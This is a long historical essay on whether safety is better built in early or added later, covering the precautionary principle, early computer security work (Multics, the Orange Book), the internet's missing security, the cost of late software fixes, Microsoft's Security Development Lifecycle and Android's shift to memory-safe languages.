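In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on late lessons from early warnings, Hansen and Tickner tested the common objection that early action leads to expensive false alarms. They examined 88 cases that critics had presented as needless regulation and judged only four to be genuine false alarms on which regulators had acted: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many other cases the danger was real or the evidence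 was still unsettled, and in some the authorities had never regulated.

Four out of 88 is about 4.5 per cent, but this does not mean that early warnings are right 95 per cent of the time. The cases were critics' favourite examples, not a random sample of warnings or regulations. Unsettled cases might still turn out to be false alarms. An alarm that regulators ignored cannot count as a regulatory mistake, but it is still evidence of how reliable warnings are. Classifying the cases also required judgment, and readers less sympathetic to precaution might have classified some of them differently.

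The review's count also does not measure whether regulators chose good remedies, which is especially relevant to reactors. A regulator can be right about a danger and still choose a remedy that costs too much or does not work. The review is good evidence that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms, but it does not show how likely a particular warning is to be true.

### A small model of the choice

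A simple calculation can show how much certainty early action needs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that an early safeguard costs *e*. Let *p* be the chance that the harm is real and that this safeguard fits it. If designers wait and the harm is real, they pay for a retrofit costing *r* times as much, and society suffers harm *H* before the correction takes effect. Acting early has the lower expected cost if:

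*e* < *p*(*re* + *H*)

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the lowest chance that justifies acting, *e* ÷ (*re* + *H*). With *e* set at 1, the threshold looks like this:

| | Little harm before correction (*H* = 0.5) | Great harm before correction (*H* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap retrofit (*r* = 1.2) | 59% | 5% |
| Expensive retrofit (*r* = 10) | 10% | 3% |

If a retrofit costs ten times as much as building safety in at the start and the harm would be great, about a 3 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify acting early. If the retrofit costs only a fifth more and works before much harm occurs, designers should wait unless the danger is more likely than not. When the expected harm is great, the cost of the retrofit hardly affects the decision. The extra cost of late fixes, which software engineers have tried to measure, therefore matters most when the harm is modest.

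The three theories deal with different parts of the formula. Collingridge wanted designs with a low *r*, whose errors people would notice before *H* grew. Wildavsky wanted a society rich and adaptable enough to keep *H* small when something unexpected happens. Morone and Woodhouse wanted to spend money early to find out *p*. The formula leaves out their best option, which is to take a cheap precaution, run a test and decide again.

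It also assumes that an early safeguard causes no problems of its own and that someone can estimate *p* and *H*. For a reactor accident, a small disagreement about *p* can reverse the decision. The person deciding may also not be the one who bears the harm. A utility that expects the public to bear most of *H* will use a much smaller value for it, which raises the utility's threshold for acting early, even if its engineers do the arithmetic correctly.

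## Secure computers and the open internet, 1967 to today

Reactor engineers mostly guard against accidents, while computer security specialists have to defend against people trying to break in. American specialists described this problem clearly in 1967, when most computers were still isolated. Within twenty years they had a theory of how to build a secure computer and a few working examples, but most customers bought other systems. The internet, which took shape in the same years, went into service without encryption or any reliable way to check who had sent a message.

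### Strangers on one machine

Early computers ran one program after another. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the results. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the first worries about computer security to *time-sharing*, in which a computer switches rapidly between several people's programs so that each person seems to have the machine to themselves. By 1963, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users at once. Programmers could now find and correct a mistake immediately instead of waiting hours. But different people's programs and data sat in the same memory, and nobody in the computer room could see who was at the terminals.

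Universities had to stop one program from overwriting another, but they cared much less about users reading each other's files. The armed services saw unauthorized reading as the main danger. At a computing conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that programs "must be considered to be hostile". He wanted the operating system, the software that shares the machine among programs, to block forbidden reading as well as forbidden writing. He also wanted its critical parts to be small enough to check thoroughly.

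Peters estimated that a properly designed system of this kind would probably cost no more than 10 per cent extra. His estimate was an early version of the claim that security costs little if designers include it from the start, and it proved far too optimistic for the systems the government later asked for.

Also in 1967, a defence contractor proposed selling spare time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project. The Defense Department found it had no policy on this, and in October it set up a task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

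### The Ware and Anderson reports

The task force finished its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Defense Science Board, 1970), in February 1970. The Ware report, as it is usually known, concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system acceptably well. In a closed system, every user had a security clearance, and guards and encryption protected the terminals and lines. Nobody could yet secure an open system, which had uncleared users on unprotected lines. The task force wanted the government to influence computer designers to install controls "before the fact". Ware made a similar plea about civilian records in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970). He wanted safeguards before commercial data banks spread, because the operators might not know or care what their clients did with the data.

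However, the task force recommended relaxing the existing rules that prohibited shared computers from handling classified material, so that contractors and military centres could gain experience without waiting for a perfect solution. This resembles the cautious trial and adjustment that Morone and Woodhouse later recommended.

Few of the people who designed computers could read the Defense Science Board report. As Ware explained when it was reissued in 1979, industry at large generally had no access to it. Officials classified it as confidential until October 1975 because they worried that it would look like official policy, although its preface said that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library.

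Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought the report had described the problem but offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". In 1972 he commissioned a second study, led by the consultant James Anderson. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) stated much more bluntly that if a system was not designed for security from the start, there was "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Commercial designers had assumed that nobody would deliberately attack their systems, so their controls were designed to contain accidents and errors.

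The military already had *tiger teams*, groups of specialists who tried to break into its computers. Every attempt that the panel knew of had succeeded. The natural response was to fix the holes a team had found, which people later called *penetrate and patch*. The panel objected, mainly on logical grounds, that fixing those holes didn't show there were no others, and that even a failed attempt showed only that one particular team hadn't found a way in. An attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. Nuclear weapon engineers were reaching a similar conclusion at that time, that a clean accident record didn't prove a weapon was safe.

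The panel proposed a different design built around a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. Conceptually, the monitor consults a large table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might want to use, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. The panel set three requirements:

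1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
2. No program can get around it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel called the software part of this mechanism the *security kernel*. If the kernel is sound, a mistake elsewhere in the operating system might cause a crash but should not expose secrets.

GCOS, an operating system the Air Force used, shows why security was so hard to add later. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on GCOS for basic jobs such as reading from a disk, and GCOS ran with the memory check switched off. Anyone who could manipulate GCOS could therefore reach everything. Treating all of GCOS as the security mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check.

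MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the panel wanted $8 million for research and estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year by working around insecure machines. For example, the Air Force had to buy separate computers for different levels of secrecy and obtain high clearances for people who did not otherwise need them. The panel was asking for money, so it had an interest in making this gap look large. It also recommended interim repairs to existing systems, so even the strongest early critics of retrofits did not expect the military to do without them.

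### Design principles from working systems

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned practical experience into general advice. Jerome Saltzer had worked on Multics, a time-sharing system begun at MIT. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that he listed five principles in 1974 from what he had seen there, and that he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial the next year. The longer list has eight principles, and four of them matter most for this history:

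- *Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access needed for the job. A program that prints documents should not be able to delete them, because then an attacker who takes it over cannot delete them either.
- *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless somebody has granted it. If an administrator forgets to grant permission, a legitimate user complains and the administrator corrects the mistake. If the default is to allow access, an intruder who benefits from a similar mistake will say nothing.
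- *Complete mediation* means checking every request, including those from users who have already passed an earlier check.
- *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protective parts simple enough for people to inspect.

Designers can apply these principles without predicting particular attacks, which helps with the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma. Similarly, the safety devices in newer nuclear weapons do not require designers to predict particular accidents. But applying the principles to a finished system can be expensive. Least privilege, for example, is difficult to add to a program written on the assumption that it can reach everything.

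### Breaking into Multics

Multics was probably the best available test of designing for security early. Its developers conceived it in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine serving customers with conflicting interests, and made security a primary goal from the beginning. The Air Force hoped to use it at the Pentagon for secret and top secret work on the same system. When the Air Force asked the manufacturer, Honeywell, to improve its security, Honeywell replied that Multics was already secure enough. Schell and a young lieutenant, Paul Karger, set out to show that it was not.

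In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell reprint and reflect on their 1974 report on the security of Multics. In the original study, they found serious weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the way people ran the system, and they obtained users' passwords. They first practised on another Multics machine so that the target's operators would see little sign of trial and error, then altered the records that showed when files had changed.

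In the more worrying experiment, Karger and Schell planted a *trap door*, a hidden way past a system's controls, in the copy of Multics that its developers used at MIT. They wanted to see whether anyone would notice. Honeywell then unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless unless somebody changed one instruction. Although Karger and Schell hinted at it in their published report, nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors, another Multics customer, turned up an odd error message.

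The report also explained why rebuilding the system from its source code, the version that programmers write and read, might not remove a trap door. A *compiler* translates source code into instructions for the machine. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it inserted the trap door whenever it translated the operating system. The altered compiler could also insert the alteration into each new version of the compiler when translating its source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, later built a working example, which he described in a 1984 lecture.

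Designing Multics for security from the start did not remove the need for retrofits, but it made them easier. Two officers still broke into the system during the evaluation, though they judged it significantly better than its contemporaries and a suitable base for something stronger. Honeywell added stricter controls, and in 1985 Multics received a B2 rating, the third-highest available in the government's new scheme. Karger and Schell say that its original structure greatly helped with these additions.

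Work also began on a version of Multics with a security kernel. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work, including this project. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Air Force commanders may not have seen why their service should pay to solve a problem that the whole Defense Department shared.

Karger and Schell thought most systems on sale in 2002 were less secure than Multics had been. One common attack at the time was the *buffer overflow*, in which a program copies more data into a space than will fit, and the excess overwrites something important. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can take control of the machine. Multics rarely had this problem. Its programming language, PL/I, required a maximum length for each piece of text, an early example of the protection now associated with memory-safe languages. Its hardware could also prevent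 data from being run as a program.

Size was another concern. The core of Multics in 1973 took up about 628 kilobytes, which people then considered very large. By a rough estimate, the module that the NSA designed to make Linux more secure took up 1,767 kilobytes with its sample rules, not counting the core of Linux.

The designers of small computers had dropped many of these protections because they saw little need for them on a machine with only one user. This was reasonable until networks let strangers reach the machine. Karger and Schell were not neutral, since both had gone on to develop their own security kernels, but the technical differences they describe are real.

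### Why secure computers sold poorly

Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes how the American government shifted after 1976 from paying for secure systems to evaluating commercial products. It published its criteria in a document known as the Orange Book, which it circulated as a final draft in 1983 and issued in 1985. Ratings ran from D, for systems with little or no protection, to A1. The government hoped manufacturers would compete for good ratings and build security into their ordinary products.

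An A1 rating required a mathematical argument, partly checked by computer, that the system's detailed specification obeyed a formal model of security. It did not require a proof that the program matched the specification. Robert Boyer and J Moore, researchers in automated proof, thought the exercise was nonsense without that proof. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, thought it sensible to look for faults in the design first, because the program would have changed by the time anyone finished proving it correct.

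Proving the program as well would have been extremely slow. On one early project, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one specialist would need between about 670 and 2,000 working days to verify a 4,000-line program. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

Even A1 products found few buyers. The first, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), sold fewer than 30 units in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with the next rating down, and the company settled for the lower rating.

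Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) went further before cancelling its project, a security kernel for its popular VAX computers. It conceived the kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but did not begin full testing with customers until late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The kernel could not use Ethernet, the standard office network, and many customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations. Export rules would also have made it hard to sell the kernel abroad, even to close allies. Steven Lipner, a DEC manager who had served on Anderson's panel in 1972 and later wrote the Orange Book's history, cancelled the project because he thought the market was too small to justify the cost of fixing these problems.

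The secure systems had drawbacks that could put off even customers who wanted security. Much of the effort went into separating levels of military secrecy, which an ordinary business had little use for. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, high development costs and the small number of users kept such features out of commercial products. DEC's customers would also have had to accept an out-of-date machine, largely because building and checking the secure version took so long. In the meantime, ordinary computers improved quickly, and programmers wrote applications for those.

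Buyers also struggle to judge security because, unlike price or speed, it depends partly on flaws that nobody has found yet. A manufacturer that spends years removing such flaws charges more and releases its product later, with little improvement that buyers can see. Karger and Schell report two complaints that could both be true. Manufacturers blamed customers for refusing to pay for security, while customers said nobody had offered them a mainstream product with that choice.

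Multics avoided part of this problem because Honeywell shipped its security improvements to every customer, so anyone writing an application for Multics had to make it work with the controls. Other manufacturers sold secure versions of their systems as an option, and many application developers did not know these versions existed.

The idea of a small, trustworthy kernel survived. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel's code, about 8,700 lines, matched its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Cloud computing has brought back the shared machine. Providers usually give each customer a separate simulated computer, which is close to the "shared machine" design that Anderson described in 1972. They have a strong commercial reason to maintain the separation, because some of their customers compete with each other.

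### What the internet left out

The ARPANET, the experimental network that grew into the internet, began operating in 1969 with funding from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. On 1 January 1983 it switched to TCP and IP, two protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging data, that still carry nearly all internet traffic. They divide data into packets, label each packet with the addresses of its sender and receiver, and pass the packets from one network to the next.

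The original internet protocols did not encrypt packets, so anyone who controlled a machine along the way could read or change the contents. They also did not check the sender's address, so a computer could send packets with a false one.

Two other basic systems had similar gaps. The Domain Name System, introduced in 1983, translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A computer looking up an address could not reliably tell a genuine answer from a forged one. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, introduced in 1989, to announce which addresses they can reach. In the protocol's original form, networks accepted their neighbours' announcements without checking them.

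In February 2008, that trust let a mistake in Pakistan disrupt YouTube around the world. Pakistan Telecom wanted to block YouTube inside the country, so it announced its own route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked to a larger carrier, which passed it on to the rest of the world. Routers prefer the route that covers the narrowest range of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's was narrower than YouTube's. For about two hours, much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and never reached YouTube, and attackers can divert traffic the same way on purpose.

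### Why the designers left it out

The most familiar explanation is that the early users all trusted each other. Alex McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET, said in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that his team thought they were building a prototype, and that somebody would later learn from their mistakes and do things differently. He said they might have thought about attackers a little, but mostly they were working with friendly people.

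The historian Bradley Fidler calls this explanation incomplete. In a parallel project, the Defense Department began designing an encryption system for its networks in 1973 and had it working by 1976. In 1983 the military responded to the ARPANET's growth by moving its computers onto a separate network. People in the department therefore knew that an open network needed protection, but their work did not become part of the civilian design.

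Vint Cerf, who designed TCP and IP with Robert Kahn, has said that he worked with the NSA on a secure version of the internet in the 1970s, but could not share its cryptography with his other colleagues because it was classified. He has also said that he thought security could be added later.

The internet's designers put other goals ahead of security. In a 1988 paper on the internet's design philosophy, the computer scientist David Clark explained that the main goal was to connect existing networks. He listed seven further goals in order of importance, from surviving the loss of part of the network to keeping account of who used its resources, but protection against hostile users was not among them. The historian Janet Abbate also stresses openness. The designers wanted anyone to be able to attach any kind of machine, whereas the owner of the American telephone system fought even the use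 of plastic attachments to the receiver.

Encryption would have been difficult to build into the early internet. It was slow on 1970s computers without special hardware. Older methods also required both sides to have the same secret key in advance. Armies could deliver keys by courier, but this was impractical for strangers on an open network. Public-key cryptography, which solves this problem, first appeared in published work in 1976, when the internet's basic design was already well advanced.

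In *Nobody cared about security*, Rosenthal (2018), a retired engineer who took part in some of this work, blames the law most of all for the lack of built-in encryption. He points out that the United States classed cryptography as a munition. Exporting software that contained it, or even software with a place to plug it in, required a licence negotiated case by case. The ARPANET had reached Norway and Britain by 1973, so a network with built-in encryption would have had to stay inside the United States.

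The export rules still mattered when the web took off. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export encryption with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a web session protected this way in about eight days, using ordinary computers at his institute. Companies could either make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, or leave encryption out, as many smaller developers did. By 2000 the rules had loosened enough for a company to sell one strong version almost everywhere.

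Export law cannot explain all of the neglect, though Rosenthal makes a good case for the years before 2000. Some protections did not need strong cryptography. Peter Kirstein, who connected Britain to the ARPANET in 1973, worried that officials would accuse him of letting outsiders misuse the network, so he put a password on his gateway from the start. He believed it was the first on the ARPANET, and he reported no security breach over that link in 15 years. Most of the network's other builders lacked his personal reason to care about security.

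Habits were also slow to change after attacks began. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Carpenter (2026) recalls that the physics laboratory CERN saw simple attacks from about 1986 and appointed its first network security specialist around 1988. Internet technical standards normally had a security section from about 1989, but most of these sections remained weak for years. Carpenter's title comes from a sentence that standards writers used "quite liberally" to avoid the subject.

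The explanations probably fit different periods. In the 1970s, strong security was hard to include even for people who wanted it, because cryptography was immature and classified, and the designers had more urgent problems. In the 1990s, the law was a serious obstacle. Neither explains well why most web traffic remained unencrypted for another decade and a half after 2000.

### Adding security to a running network

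Rosenthal argues that the original design made later security easier. The ARPANET's engineers had left most functions to the computers at the edges of the network, and the network itself only moved packets. Two computers could therefore start encrypting their traffic without any change to the network between them. Netscape, an early browser company, released a working system for this within about two years of the first popular browser. The "https" in a web address now refers to that system's successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS).

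When a browser connects to a site, the site sends a certificate containing a public key. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that browser makers trust, has signed the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to whoever controls the site's domain name. The browser checks the signature, and the two computers then set up a shared secret key to encrypt the rest of their communication.

Web encryption took much less time to invent than to become widely used. According to Google, only about 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in its Chrome browser were encrypted in 2015, two decades after Netscape's first release. By about 2020 the figure was 95 to 99 per cent, and it has stayed there. Faster processors had reduced the time encryption took, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had shown how much unencrypted traffic governments were collecting. From late 2015 a non-profit service called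 Let's Encrypt gave out free certificates automatically, so site owners no longer had to pay or do much work. In 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", an example of how a handful of browser makers could in effect set a rule for millions of sites.

Secure routing has been adopted more slowly. Since about 2012, the holder of a block of internet addresses has been able to publish a signed statement of which network may announce them. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with it. In May 2024, these statements for the first time covered more than half of the routes for the older and still most common type of internet address. Signing takes fairly little effort, but it protects the signer only if other networks reject conflicting announcements. A few very large carriers now do so, which also protects many smaller networks that connect through them.

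These statements confirm only where a route ends. An attacker can still claim to be one step away from the rightful network. A stronger system called BGPsec, standardised in 2017, has each network sign its own step, but almost nobody uses it. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a route crosses four networks, each of which has a 50 per cent chance of having adopted the system:

chance that all four have adopted it = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6 per cent

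The first networks to adopt it would pay the full cost and get very little protection. A site that adopts web encryption, by contrast, protects all its visitors immediately because their browsers already support it.

Secure naming has done worst by some measures. Engineers published the first standard for signing Domain Name System answers in 1997, replaced it in 2005, and signed the system's top level in 2010. In the mid-2020s about a third of internet users relied on services that checked the signatures, but only around one in twenty .com names had them. If signing and checking were unrelated, a randomly chosen user looking up a randomly chosen .com name would be protected less than 2 per cent of the time.

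The owner of a domain name also takes a risk by signing it. A mistake can make a site unreachable for everyone whose service checks signatures, as happened to the messaging company Slack in 2021. The benefit is modest because web encryption already protects against many of the same attacks. A forged answer may send a browser to the wrong machine, but that machine usually cannot show a valid certificate.

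| Retrofit | Adoption | Who pays | Who benefits | Does partial adoption help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | 95–99% of Chrome page loads | The site owner, now very little | The site and its visitors | Yes, immediately |
| Signed route origins | Over half of routes (2024) | The address holder, and the networks that check | The address holder and its users | Yes, if large carriers check |
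| Signed routes at every step (BGPsec) | Almost none | Every network on the route | Mostly other networks | Very little |
| Signed names | About 5% of .com names; a third of users check | The name's owner, who also risks an outage | Visitors whose service checks | Only where both sides take part |

The Netherlands offers some evidence that these incentives matter more than the technology. The organisation that runs the .nl domain gave the companies that sell its names a discount for each name they signed. More than half of .nl names are now signed, although the software is the same as for .com. Sweden also offered discounts and has a high signing rate. Both countries also had enthusiastic technical communities, which may explain part of their large lead over .com.

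Cerf was therefore right about the web, though it took about 25 years. He has been only partly right about routes and names, and the weakness there also affects the web. Before issuing a certificate, an authority usually connects to the site over the ordinary internet to check that the applicant controls it. In February 2022 attackers diverted the route to a server used by KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency service, obtained a valid certificate for it and stole about $1.9 million. Since 2025 the rules have required certificate authorities to repeat the check from several places on the internet, because a false route often does not reach all of those places.

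## What late fixes cost in commercial software, 1976 to today

Securing the internet took decades partly because thousands of separate owners had to act. A company that sells a program can usually change it alone, so commercial software is a simpler test of what late fixes cost. A few large projects in the 1970s are the source of a figure engineers often repeat, that a defect costs up to 100 times as much to correct after release as at the start of a project. A much bigger test in 2016 did not find that delay generally raised the cost of fixes. The results when Microsoft and Google changed how they wrote new code are better evidence for early safeguards.

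### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace company TRW, described how software errors cost more to fix the later they are found, in a 1976 article and in his textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). His best-known chart plots the cost of a fix against the stage at which the team finds the error. For large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold from the first stage to the last.

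It is plausible that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. A project begins with requirements, which are statements of what the program should do. If one is wrong and nobody notices, programmers may write hundreds of lines of code to satisfy it, testers will check the code against it, and somebody will explain the result in the manual. Correcting the requirement then means redoing all of this work.

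*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the evidence behind Boehm's chart, which combined data on large systems from IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. The original studies did not publish their individual data points, and two of them did not make clear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. Boehm also had data from smaller projects, where the curve was much flatter. In 2001 he and Victor Basili wrote that the ratio for small, non-critical systems was closer to 5 to 1, but people who repeat the figure often leave this out.

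Almost every later citation that Menzies and colleagues checked led back to Boehm. For example, a 2004 paper on NASA software listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Several of the others used invented examples.

Boehm's curve had some independent support. The NASA paper's own data, from five projects, fitted it. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a series of workshops that late fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, though they did not supply the underlying data. But at NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain less serious defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

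### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and design tools. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which programmers log their working time in minutes and record the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed.

The researchers estimated the cost of a fix by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it caught. The median times were short, and most of them rose only a little:

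| Stage at which the defect arose | Caught in that stage's own review | Caught in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only one increase in the study was statistically significant. Mistakes made in planning took a median of 8 minutes to fix if programmers caught them in the first review, and 24 minutes if they caught them while testing individual units of code.

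Fix times varied so much that the tests could easily have missed a modest rise. At the 90th percentile, requirements defects took 42 minutes to fix in the first review and 126 minutes in system testing, three times as long. A doubling or tripling is therefore quite possible for some kinds of defect, but a hundredfold increase would have been obvious.

The biggest limitation is that none of the data came from after release. The researchers replied that the older studies had also reported steep rises before delivery, so a general effect should have appeared in their own records. That is reasonable, but the cost of fixing software after release remains untested.

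The projects were also mostly small. The median team had six people and finished in about two months. All the teams had chosen a disciplined method designed to catch errors early, and two of the study's four authors worked for the institute that developed it. The researchers concluded that the effect is not a universal law, though it might persist in very large or complicated systems. Boehm's data came from systems of that kind, so the two results may not conflict.

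### Three different costs

Neither dataset shows what the same defect would have cost to fix at two different times. The defects that survive until late testing may be the difficult ones.

The average cost per defect can also rise when nothing has become harder to fix. Suppose a round of testing takes 20 hours to run and each repair takes one more hour:

- If the test finds 20 defects, the cost is (20 + 20) ÷ 20 = 2 hours per defect.
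- If careful early work has left only 2 defects, the cost is (20 + 2) ÷ 2 = 11 hours per defect.

The second team spent much less in total, but its late defects look more than five times as expensive. Menzies and colleagues acknowledged that their method could exaggerate costs in this way. Since this distortion would tend to make late fixes look more expensive, it strengthens their finding that costs did not rise steeply.

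Changing a system's architecture, or basic structure, is a different job from repairing an ordinary defect. The researchers give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose overall design has to be right early because a bad decision may be too expensive to reverse. Engineers can still change the software for its lifts and radar displays later if the connections between the parts are well defined. The Air Force's GCOS operating system had an architectural problem because so much of it ran with the memory check switched off, and correcting individual defects would not have changed that.

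A third kind of cost is the damage a breach does, which may have little to do with the programmer's work. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that the company had released a fix for six months earlier. Most of the cost fell on people whose machines still ran the old version. In the cost model used earlier for reactors, Boehm's ratio is *r* and this damage is part of *H*, so acting early can be worthwhile even when the repair is cheap.

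### Microsoft stops to retrain its developers

In 2001, two worms that exploited flaws in Microsoft's web server software, Code Red and Nimda, did much to change the company's priorities. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, about a month after Microsoft issued a fix. After Nimda, the consulting firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to consider switching to a competitor's web server. Microsoft now had a commercial reason to care about security, which makers of high-security computers had struggled to create in the 1980s.

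On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees to put security ahead of new features when they had to choose. The Windows division stopped most development in February. About 8,500 engineers took security training, then searched their code for weaknesses. Microsoft had expected the work to take a month. Gates later said that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

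Much of this work was a retrofit, since programmers had already written most of the next server version of Windows. The review also missed a flaw in Windows Server 2003, the first version released after it, and the Blaster worm spread through that flaw in August 2003. However, that version's new protection against buffer overflows generally made the attacked program crash instead of letting the worm in.

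In 2004 Microsoft made a permanent process mandatory for most of its products. It became known as the Security Development Lifecycle, and one of its leaders was Steven Lipner, who had cancelled DEC's secure kernel more than a decade earlier. It puts security tasks into each stage of ordinary development:

1. Developers take regular security training.
2. During design, they carry out *threat modelling*, in which they list what an attacker might want, how the attacker might get it and what would stop them.
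3. During coding, they avoid functions known to cause trouble and run tools that search the code for common mistakes.
4. During testing, they use *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails.
5. Before release, security specialists review the product and can hold it back.

Unlike the government's highest security rating in the 1980s, the process requires no mathematical argument and applies to the products that most customers already buy.

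Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, was the first desktop version of Windows to go through the whole process. Microsoft counted about 45 per cent fewer publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Vista's first year than in the first year of Windows XP, released in 2001.

The comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from the process. A count of disclosed vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look and which products interest them. More researchers were looking by 2007, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But Vista sold slowly, and attackers were turning to other companies' programs, such as document readers and browser add-ons, which could have made the improvement look larger. Vista also had new defences that made flaws harder to exploit, and Microsoft had no comparable version built without the process. The process probably helped, because so many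 parts of it deal with known causes of vulnerabilities, but the figures do not show which parts mattered or whether they were worth their cost.

### Android changes only its new code

Google's approach with Android, its phone operating system, was narrower and produced clearer data. A program is *memory-safe* if it can use only the memory set aside for it, and only while that memory remains set aside. A buffer overflow breaks the first condition, and a *use-after-free* error breaks the second, because the program uses memory it has already given up, which may now hold something else.

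C and C++ leave most of the work of memory safety to the programmer. Java and Kotlin, which Android also uses, manage memory automatically while the program runs, which can be too slow or unpredictable for the lowest levels of an operating system. Rust is designed for those levels. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use that memory after its release. Rust also checks that the program stays within the limits of a buffer as it runs. Programmers can bypass some of these rules, but they must mark the code as "unsafe", which shows reviewers where to look.

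Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. It left most of the old C and C++ in place. By Android 13, in 2022, most of the new code was in a memory-safe language, according to Google (2022). The results since then look like this:

| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 and 2021 | More than half | |
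| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2023 | Between 24% and 35% | Slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Below 20% | |

The percentage for 2022 comes from LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*, a summary of Google's announcement. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) gives the figures for 2024, and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) gives the latest share. The drop in the number of cases matters because the percentage could have fallen just because other kinds of vulnerability increased.

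It may seem odd that leaving the old code alone worked so well. The explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. As people use, test and attack a program, they find its flaws and programmers fix them, so each year's code gradually becomes safer. Google models this as exponential decay, with an average vulnerability lasting 2.5 years:

share of the original vulnerabilities left after *t* years = *e*^(−*t*/2.5)

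Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities. Programmers add 400 a year with new code, and people find and fix 400 a year in the existing code, so the total stays the same. Then the programmers switch to a language that prevents these mistakes and add no more. The old code still improves at its usual rate:

- after one year, about 670 vulnerabilities remain
- after two and a half years, about 370
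- after five years, about 135

If the switch had prevented only half of the new vulnerabilities, about 570 would remain after five years. Neither case involves rewriting any old code.

The same calculation shows why rewriting everything would have been a poor use of time. New code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code, so writing new code safely prevents far more vulnerabilities than replacing the same amount of old code. A broader study of open-source software found longer vulnerability lifetimes, which would reduce the ratio to 3.4. Google therefore focused on making Rust work smoothly alongside C++.

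The decay is only an average, and it depends on people continuing to look for old flaws and fix them. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical memory flaw in the Android code that makes preview images. The flaw could let an attacker take over a phone without the user touching anything. Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026) reports that the file is in C++ and has a copyright date of 2017, although nobody has said when the flaw itself appeared.

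### How much credit Rust deserves

Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation does not prove causation. The company was also hardening its older code during these years, and there is no comparison version of Android whose programmers kept using C++. Still, the decline closely followed the change in languages and was somewhat larger than the company's simulation had predicted.

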